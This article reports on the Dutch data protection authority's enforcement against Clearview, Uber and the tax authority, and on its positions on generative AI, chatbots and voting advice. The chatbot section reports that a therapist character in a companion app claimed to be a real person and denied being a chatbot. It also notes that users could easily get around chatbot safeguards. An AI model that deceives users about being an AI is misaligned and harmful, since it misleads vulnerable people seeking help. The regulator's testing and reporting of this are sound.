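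Oddly, Clearview contested enforcement in the United Kingdom but not in the Netherlands. PwC Legal thought this was because Clearview holds that European authorities have no power over it. No court has tested the AP's factual assumptions, and Clearview now has little chance of challenging them there.

A final decision does not guarantee payment. Clearview has no known assets in the Netherlands that the Dutch state could seize, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. When the AP announced its decision, Clearview had not paid its fines in France and Greece, as Computable reported in *AP legt Clearview miljoenenboete op voor illegale gezichtsherkenning* (2024). France had already added a further penalty after Clearview did not pay the first one, according to Fortune's *Facial recognition firm Clearview fined €30.5 million* (2024). By early December 2026, neither the AP nor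 Clearview appeared to have announced payment of the Dutch fine. In *60 miliard tváří*, Vlačihová called the Clearview case a test of Europe's means of enforcing the GDPR and said it was not going well.

Wolfsen had expected this problem, so when the AP announced the fine, it was examining whether it could hold Clearview's directors personally responsible. He argued that directors are already liable if they know their company is breaking the GDPR, have the authority to stop it and choose not to, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million* (2024). Experts disputed this, according to heise online's *Clearview*.

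The idea has practical appeal because a director may want to travel to Europe or own property there. But more than two years later, the AP does not seem to have published any result of the inquiry or taken action against a director.

PwC Legal expected the AI Act to leave Clearview less room to argue. The act bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by scraping photos indiscriminately. But it mainly covers systems sold or used in the EU, or whose results are used there. If Clearview has no European customers, the GDPR's monitoring rule may apply to it more easily than the AI Act does.

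### Uber

Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. When a company operates in several EU countries, the authority in the country where it has its main establishment leads the investigation, so the AP handles complaints about Uber from all over the EU.

The Uber case began in 2020, when the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The AP opened its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*. The complaint has since led to three fines. The AP had already fined Uber once, for reporting a data breach too late.

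| Decision | Fine | Reason | Contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | €600,000 | Late report of a data breach | No |
| 11 December 2023 | €10 million | Poor information for drivers about their data | Yes |
| 22 July 2024 | €290 million | Transfers of drivers' data to the United States | Yes |
| 17 August 2026 | €824.99 million | Automated decisions about drivers, and poor information about them | Yes |

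The 2024 fine was for data that Uber sent to the United States without the protection the GDPR requires. Wolfsen defended the fine on the grounds that governments outside Europe can tap data on a large scale, according to DW's *Dutch watchdog fines Uber over driver data protection*. The technology industry objected that the EU and the United States had taken three years to agree on a new legal framework. Alexandre Roure, who headed European policy at an industry association, told Fortune (2024) that companies could not halt traffic on the world's busiest internet route during that time, and that the authorities had given them no useful guidance.

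The 2026 decision is the most important for algorithm supervision because it applies Article 22, the GDPR's restriction on automated decision-making. Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customer ratings. It might flag a driver, for example, on suspicion of taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare or accepting a trip without intending to complete it. The system then blocked the driver's account before any employee had looked at the case, and the driver could no longer earn money through Uber. According to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), suspected fraud led to a temporary block, while low ratings could lead to a temporary or permanent one.

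The AP also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. A driver who doesn't know that software made the decision, or why, can't easily contest it.

News reports differ on the period. Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, gave it as 2018 to 2022, while Gore-Langton (2026), in *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, gave 2020 to 2022. The longer period is more likely to be right, because Sterling's agency, Reuters, had reviewed the decision, and PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* gives the same years as Sterling. The CNIL's announcement does not mention a period. Uber has since stopped the practice, according to the AP.

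The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Uber's was about €44.5 billion in 2025, so the AP could have fined it up to about €1.78 billion. The AP chose about 1.85% of turnover, a little under half the maximum. The maximum is based on turnover in the year before the decision, not the years of the offence, so it rises if the company grows during a long investigation.

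Uber called the fine disproportionate and appealed. It argued that few drivers were affected, and that in 2021 only 126 in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings. That number covers one year and excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, so it is little help in estimating the total. The AP has not published a total either.

Uber's other arguments are stronger. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations, which contradicts the AP's finding. If Uber can prove this, the most serious part of the case fails. That would leave the temporary suspensions, which Uber said were usually brief. A court would have to decide whether briefly losing access to work affects a driver significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. The AP thinks it does, because the driver's income stops immediately. Monique Verdier, its deputy chair, said that a human should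 have looked at these decisions first.

Verdier announced the fine because Wolfsen had left. The AP made the decision 16 days into Potjewijd's term, after investigating for more than five years under Wolfsen. It is fair to count the case as part of Wolfsen's record, but the AP will have to defend it under Potjewijd.

Uber does not have to pay its fine yet, because Dutch law suspends GDPR fines during an objection or appeal, which may take years. A court in Luxembourg sent a €746 million fine against Amazon back to the regulator, and an analysis from May 2026 found that nearly 40% of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines had been annulled or was under challenge, PPC Land reported.

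### The tax authority in 2026

After the €2.75 million fine over the benefits data, the AP fined the tax authority another €3.7 million for its blacklist of suspected fraudsters. In April 2024, the AP put the tax authority under closer supervision (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Toezicht AP*, 2026).

At the AP's urgent request, the tax authority submitted a plan on 1 December 2025 for testing the tools that select people and businesses for checks. The AP replied in February with *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026). It approved of starting with the tools that could do the most harm and of using teams with legal, technical and ethical expertise.

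The wider results came out on 11 November 2026. The AP found that the tax authority failed on ten of the twelve points checked, according to Nieuws.nl's *Belastingdienst schendt privacyregels, oordeelt AP* (2026). Two of the failures concerned algorithms. The tax authority could not show that people were meaningfully involved in decisions that algorithms helped to make, and it did too little to prevent discrimination in its automated selection criteria.

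The first of these findings differs from the one against Uber, where the AP found that no human took part in the decisions. The tax authority's employees may well have taken part in its decisions, but it could not prove that their involvement made a difference. Under the GDPR an organisation has to be able to show that it follows the rules, so missing proof is itself a breach. In draft guidance from March 2025, the AP had written that a human assessor needs real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when necessary, so an employee who approves every result would not count.

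The AP found that the tax authority still lacks adequate safeguards against discrimination, though it did not find a new case. The finding is more troubling after the benefits scandal, because the tax authority has known for years what could go wrong.

The tax authority also did not have enough systems to record which employees viewed which data. It put citizen service numbers, which the Dutch government uses to identify people, into payment references. Someone who knew another person's number might use it to find out whether that person owed tax. The AP wrote to the tax authority about the payment references in May, in *BSN in betalingskenmerken en vorderingsnummers* (2026), and now wants it to stop using the numbers this way.

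### The call for more enforcement

Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and Amnesty International have called on the AP to enforce the law more. The figures support their case. From 2018 to 2023 the Netherlands imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases, according to EDPB statistics cited by PPC Land. Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI Inc*, an entry in a database of published GDPR fines, lists 43 Dutch fines out of 3,039, or about 1.4%, although the Netherlands has roughly 4% of the EU's population.

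The AP's three largest fines, two against Uber and one against Clearview, add up to about €1.145 billion, almost exactly the total that all the authorities in the European Economic Area imposed in 2025. Uber is contesting both of its fines, and Clearview has apparently ignored the fine against it.

The AP justifies its choices partly by pointing to the staff shortage that Wolfsen had long complained about. A large investigation like the one into Uber can occupy several people for years. A small authority may achieve more with one case that other companies notice than with dozens of small fines. It can also publish guidance, as it did on human involvement, to reach organisations it will never have time to investigate.

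This is a reasonable defence of the Uber case, because the company changed its behaviour before it had paid anything. It is a weaker defence of how the AP chose its cases. French drivers and a French human rights group prompted the Uber investigation, and Wolfsen had admitted that the AP started too few investigations on its own.

The AP has chosen to supervise the tax authority rather than punish it quickly. In the letter of May 2026, it said it aimed for a lasting improvement in the protection of personal data. A fine would mostly move money from one part of the state to another, while a plan with deadlines may change the software. But after two and a half years of closer supervision, the tax authority still failed ten of twelve checks, and the AP can also order changes under penalty.

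## Positions on generative AI and chatbots

Developers train generative AI on enormous collections of text and images, much of it scraped (copied by software) from public websites. Those websites contain names, photos, opinions and sometimes medical histories, so the GDPR applies from the moment of collection. Like Clearview, a developer that scrapes millions of pages has neither consent from the people on them nor a contract with them, so in practice its only possible legal basis is legitimate interest.

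Wolfsen at first thought that developers of generative AI were unlikely to have a legal ground for using scraped personal data. He gave this view after the interior ministry asked the AP in 2023 about a plan to discourage civil servants from using online generative AI. His reply of 11 October, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Concept-standpunt gebruik online generatieve AI Rijksoverheid* (2023), added that nobody checks scraped text for accuracy, and that it might be impossible to correct or delete what a model has learned about a person.

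### The dispute over legitimate interest

An organisation that relies on legitimate interest must pass three tests: its interest must be legitimate, it must need the personal data to pursue that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The AP was unusually strict about the first test. It held that the law had to recognise the interest, so an organisation with a purely commercial interest failed before anyone considered how the processing affected people.

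In December 2019 the AP applied this reading to the KNLTB, the Dutch lawn tennis association, which had sold its members' data to two sponsors without asking them. The AP fined the association €525,000, partly because it had relied on purely commercial interests, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *CJEU rules on scope of legitimate interest basis under the GDPR*. The association appealed, and in September 2022 the Amsterdam district court put questions to the EU Court of Justice.

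Dutch lawyers had objected early on. Jansen (2020), in a computer law journal, found the fine poorly reasoned and partly at odds with legislative history and case law. The association's competent body had approved the deal, and Jansen wondered whose interest the AP was serving. Hogan Lovells' *CJEU clears the air* said the AP's reading was too strict and hindered business.

A decent argument also supports the AP's side. Data protection is a fundamental right. If a company may weigh any commercial interest against it, people depend on the company to do so fairly, and a small supervisor will check only a few cases.

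The Court of Justice ruled against the AP on 4 October 2024. According to Simmons & Simmons' *ECJ rules on commercial interests as legitimate interest* (2024), an interest does not have to appear in legislation to be legitimate, and a commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful. But the judges also pointed out that the association could have told its members beforehand and asked whether they wanted sponsors to have their data, which made it doubtful whether the association could pass the second test.

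The two sides settled a year later. The AP cut the fine to €250,000, and the cost of a joint privacy campaign could lower it further, according to MLex's *Dutch tennis association KNLTB sees GDPR fine cut by more than half* (2025). The AP expected to take a final decision in June 2026.

The AP had lost a case over legitimate interest before. It fined VoetbalTV, a start-up that filmed amateur football matches, €575,000, but a court found that it had not properly explained why the company lacked a legitimate interest, Computable reported. By then VoetbalTV was bankrupt. In its 2024 annual report, the AP acknowledged that the Court of Justice had corrected it. When Wolfsen left, Meijer and Brand's *New chair of the Netherlands' DPA* still described his interpretation as "ultra-strict" and a source of major controversies.

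The ruling came five months after the Clearview decision and probably would not have changed the outcome, because Clearview had failed on other grounds as well. It mattered more for AI developers. Their commercial motive no longer disqualifies them, so the dispute is now about whether they need the data and how the scraping affects people.

### The conditions for developers

On 23 May 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) published *GDPR preconditions for generative AI*, a set of draft rules for consultation. The AP now saw a way to develop generative AI lawfully, but estimated that the vast majority of existing models fell short. It also repeated a warning from its earlier guidance on scraping that developers cannot assume legitimate interest applies and have to assess each case.

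| Stage | What the AP expects |
|---|---|
| Collecting data | A legal ground, narrow collection criteria, and an exception for any specially protected data |
| Cleaning data | Removal of as much personal data as possible before training |
| Training and fine-tuning | A system for people who want to see, correct or delete their data |
| Setting purposes | Specific purposes, announced before the processing starts |
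| Using the model | As little incorrect or unwanted personal data in the output as possible |

Narrow criteria help with both remaining tests. Developers that copy everything will find it hard to show that they needed all of it. They have a much better case if they leave out health forums and anonymise the rest before training.

The greatest obstacle to scraping is specially protected data, such as information about someone's health, religion or political views. As with Clearview's biometric codes, a developer needs a specific exception to use such data, for example because the person has clearly made them public. A developer may be able to use that exception if a man writes about his own depression on an open blog, but not if his sister writes about it. The AP wants developers to settle whether an exception applies before they scrape, which is nearly impossible for anyone who scrapes indiscriminately.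 It accepted that such data form a small part of the total, but still considered collecting them unlawful.

Search engines also copy the web indiscriminately, but the Court of Justice requires their operators to examine specially protected data only after someone asks for removal. The AP considered extending this leniency to AI developers but decided against it for the time being, because a developer cannot reliably delete a fact from a trained model the way a search engine can delete a result. The AP did not rule out that the Court might decide otherwise.

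European supervisors have since moved slightly towards the developers' position. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), dated 7 July 2026, accept that the search engine ruling can be relevant when a developer collects such data incidentally and in small amounts, provided the developer has taken measures to keep the data out and to stop the model from spreading them. The draft suggests skipping websites that structurally contain certain kinds of data or that clearly oppose scraping. If this position survives the consultation, a careful developer may have a lawful option that the AP's draft did not offer.

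The AP's rules for organisations that build on someone else's model are difficult to reconcile. A hospital might, for example, adapt a general model to draft replies to patients. If the developer has verifiably anonymised the model, the GDPR covers only the patient data that the hospital feeds into it, not the model itself. Otherwise the hospital must check how the developer obtained the training data, and it may not use the model if it finds specially protected data among them.

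Yet the AP thought it plausible that general models contain such data. A thorough check would therefore rule out almost every model that the developer has not anonymised, even though the AP also wrote that using these models is not inherently unlawful. As drafted, the rule would restrict a hospital that investigates properly more than one that barely checks.

Deleting personal data is another practical problem. A developer can search its training data for a person and remove what it finds, but the model has already been trained on those data. In May 2025 the AP saw retraining as the only solution, and suggested that developers replace old models quickly. A filter that keeps a name out of the answers helps, but the AP does not accept this as deletion, because the data are still in the model. A hospital like the one in the example usually doesn't have the training data, so the AP wants its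 contract with the developer to guarantee either access to the data or a new model. The AP considered it unlawful to supply a model without such agreements.

A model may repeat personal data from its training, or it may make up something plausible about a real person. In the second case there is nothing to delete, but the organisation has to show that the model did not learn the statement from training data.

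The AP planned to publish the final conditions later in 2025. In February 2026 it finished the broader accompanying policy paper, *Verantwoord vooruit*, and promised to publish the legal guidance that year. Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA sets its course for 2026–2028 with three strategic priorities* also lists the guidance among the AP's plans for 2026. The guidance does not seem to have come out by early December, so developers still have only the draft.

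EU legislators may settle part of the matter first. In October 2026 the member states backed a change to the GDPR that would treat training AI on personal data as a legitimate interest, according to Security.NL's *EU-lidstaten voor het trainen van AI op gegevens van EU-burgers* (2026). The privacy organisation noyb objected that companies could then use almost any data they had collected over the past decades, including data on people who were never their customers. The member states still have to negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. If the change becomes law, it will go much further than the judges did in the tennis case.

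### Chatbots as friends and therapists

For the fourth RAN, published in February 2025, the AP also tested how nine chatbot apps behave in use. Some were "companion" apps, which imitate a friend or partner, and others claimed to improve users' mental health. The AP's summary, *In het kort* (2025), does not name the apps. People around the world downloaded AI chatbots 630 million times in the first eight months of 2024.

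The AP tested whether the apps were open and consistent about being AI, how they responded to mental health problems, and what they did in a crisis. The crisis test had three versions, in which the user only hinted at distress, hinted at an action, or stated the crisis outright. The AP checked whether the chatbots referred the user to official help, which they hardly ever did.

On 21 October 2024, a tester asked the therapist character in a companion app whether it was a person. It said it was a "100% real live person" and, when asked again, denied being a chatbot. Someone who believes this may trust the advice more and see less reason to call a human therapist.

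The AP judged this generation of apps insufficiently transparent, unreliable and risky in a crisis. It wanted transparency built into the conversation, and pointed to the AI Act's ban on manipulative and deceptive AI that causes significant harm, which had applied since 2 February 2025. The AP warned users and developers but did not issue an order or a fine. Nine apps are a small sample of the market, and companies constantly replace the underlying models, so the results reflect late 2024 better than the end of 2026.

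A year later, in the sixth edition, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) noted some improvements. OpenAI had changed ChatGPT after criticism of its use for therapy, Anthropic's Claude could end certain conversations, and Meta had announced measures to make chats with children less risky. The AP doubted that these changes were enough, because users could often get around the safeguards easily and some companies were adding sexually explicit features.

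In the same edition, the AP warned that children and teenagers still lack adequate protection. They use chatbots for homework, and increasingly for emotional advice and company. Vulnerable young people use them relatively often and are less able to judge the risks. The AP made a limited commitment to follow developments closely.

In 2023, the AP asked a technology company to account for how a chatbot in an app popular with children handled personal data. Wolfsen mentioned this in his letter to the ministry without naming the company. He also reported that the AP had asked OpenAI for clarification about ChatGPT, and that European supervisors were coordinating their questions in a task force. Neither inquiry appears to have led to a Dutch fine.

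### Voting advice

Before the parliamentary election of October 2025, the AP tested four well-known chatbots as voting advisers. Dutch voters often use online voting aids, which present a list of political statements and match the user's answers to parties. The AP used the statements from two of these aids to build voter profiles that each matched one party's positions. It gave each profile to the chatbots, asked for the top three parties, and checked whether the advice matched the profile's party.

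The chatbots recommended GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats, to most left-wing progressive profiles, and the PVV, Geert Wilders's party, to most right-wing conservative ones. They almost never recommended centrist parties, even to profiles modelled on those parties. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens compared the effect to a vacuum cleaner.

An advantage of the design is that the right answer is known, because a chatbot given a profile built from one party's positions should recommend that party. But real voters rarely agree with one party on everything, and many would ask a chatbot a loose question instead of giving it a list of answers. The test therefore shows that the chatbots handled a simple task badly, but not how many people received bad advice or whether anyone voted differently as a result.

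It also does not establish the cause. The chatbots' training data may contain more about large parties because people write more about them, or the chatbots may reduce politics to left and right. Outsiders can't find out, because the companies do not disclose enough about their models. This lack of transparency was one of the AP's main objections, since voters, journalists and researchers can check how an ordinary voting aid reaches its result.

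The companies had already said they were taking measures to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice. The AP found that these measures often failed and called for effective ones. It also advised voters not to rely on chatbots, and repeated this advice for the 2026 municipal elections.

### Warnings to employers and consumers

An employee who pastes a patient's file into a public chatbot sends it to the company behind the chatbot, which may be a data breach. In *Verantwoord vooruit*, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens reported that breaches linked to generative AI were rising but gave no figure. It recommended that organisations use the technology only for a clear purpose, after a risk assessment, and with staff who understand it.

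Wolfsen had wanted much stricter rules for civil servants. The ministry's 2023 draft would "discourage" online generative AI unless providers met the legal requirements. Wolfsen found this too vague and advised a binding ban on such use unless everyone involved could show that they complied with the GDPR. Experiments would have to comply as well. He also asked why the ministry had left out municipalities, where the same concerns applied.

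The government followed this only in part. Its April 2025 position lets public bodies use generative AI under conditions, but rejects use under consumer terms. It also includes a preference for EU suppliers, according to *Kader verantwoord gebruik generatieve AI RKIs*, a framework for government research institutes. An accompanying guide gives examples of lower-risk uses.

In its most recent warning, the AP advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use because of serious risks to wearers and bystanders (Leudal.nieuws.nl, *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af*, 19 November 2026). During a simulated resuscitation, one pair wrongly indicated that an ambulance was on its way. Shops can still sell the glasses because the advice does not bind them.

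The AP relies on advice partly because many large American AI companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish authority takes the lead. In 2025, Bits of Freedom got around a similar limit, in a case where the AP had no power to act, by taking Meta to a Dutch court under the DSA. The judge ordered Meta to make it easier for users to choose a timeline without profiling.

### Dependence on American technology

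In June 2026 President Trump, citing national security, asked the American AI company Anthropic to block access to its advanced models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign countries, including allies. Wolfsen was then in his last weeks as chair. On 19 June, in an interview reported in NPO Radio 1's *Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens*, he said he found it striking that the president had not used any legal power and that the company obeyed anyway.

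Wolfsen concluded that if the American president wanted it, half the Dutch government could come to a standstill the next day. "Half" is a figure of speech, and losing a new AI model would not have that effect. His claim is better supported by his other example, in which he recalled that judges at the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost access to Gmail and could no longer make payments after the American president turned against them. Dutch public bodies depend on American companies for the same kind of everyday services.

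Wolfsen wanted to move only sensitive data and systems, such as health data, banking systems, and contact between citizens and the government. He advised large public bodies to prepare exit strategies, which he said they often lacked, so that they could quickly move their data or switch to another system. He also praised the state secretary Willemijn Aerdts for blocking an American takeover of Solvinity, which runs infrastructure for DigiD, the login system for Dutch public services. The company had appealed.

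The block on Anthropic's models was either incomplete or short-lived, at least for Mythos 5. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested that model in July, as it reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). Anthropic released successors to both models in November. A government institute may get access that a Dutch ministry or company does not, so the test is weak evidence about ordinary users' access, and the next request could still cut them off.

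Wolfsen wanted Europe to build its own AI systems and data storage as soon as possible. The AP had made a similar case in *Verantwoord vooruit*, warning that generative AI was concentrating sensitive data at unprecedented speed and making the EU dependent. It mentioned GPT-NL, a Dutch language model then in training, and the Swiss model Apertus as more responsible initiatives.

The conditions set by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) could themselves hinder European developers, who also need training data and are easier for European supervisors to reach. The AP recognised this danger in "In the bunker", one of its four scenarios for 2030, in which regulation protects people well but few companies offer AI in Europe and the EU fails to achieve the independence it wanted. The AP prefers a future that combines effective rules with European innovation. For that, developers would need to know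 which data they may use, and the AP has yet to publish its final answer.
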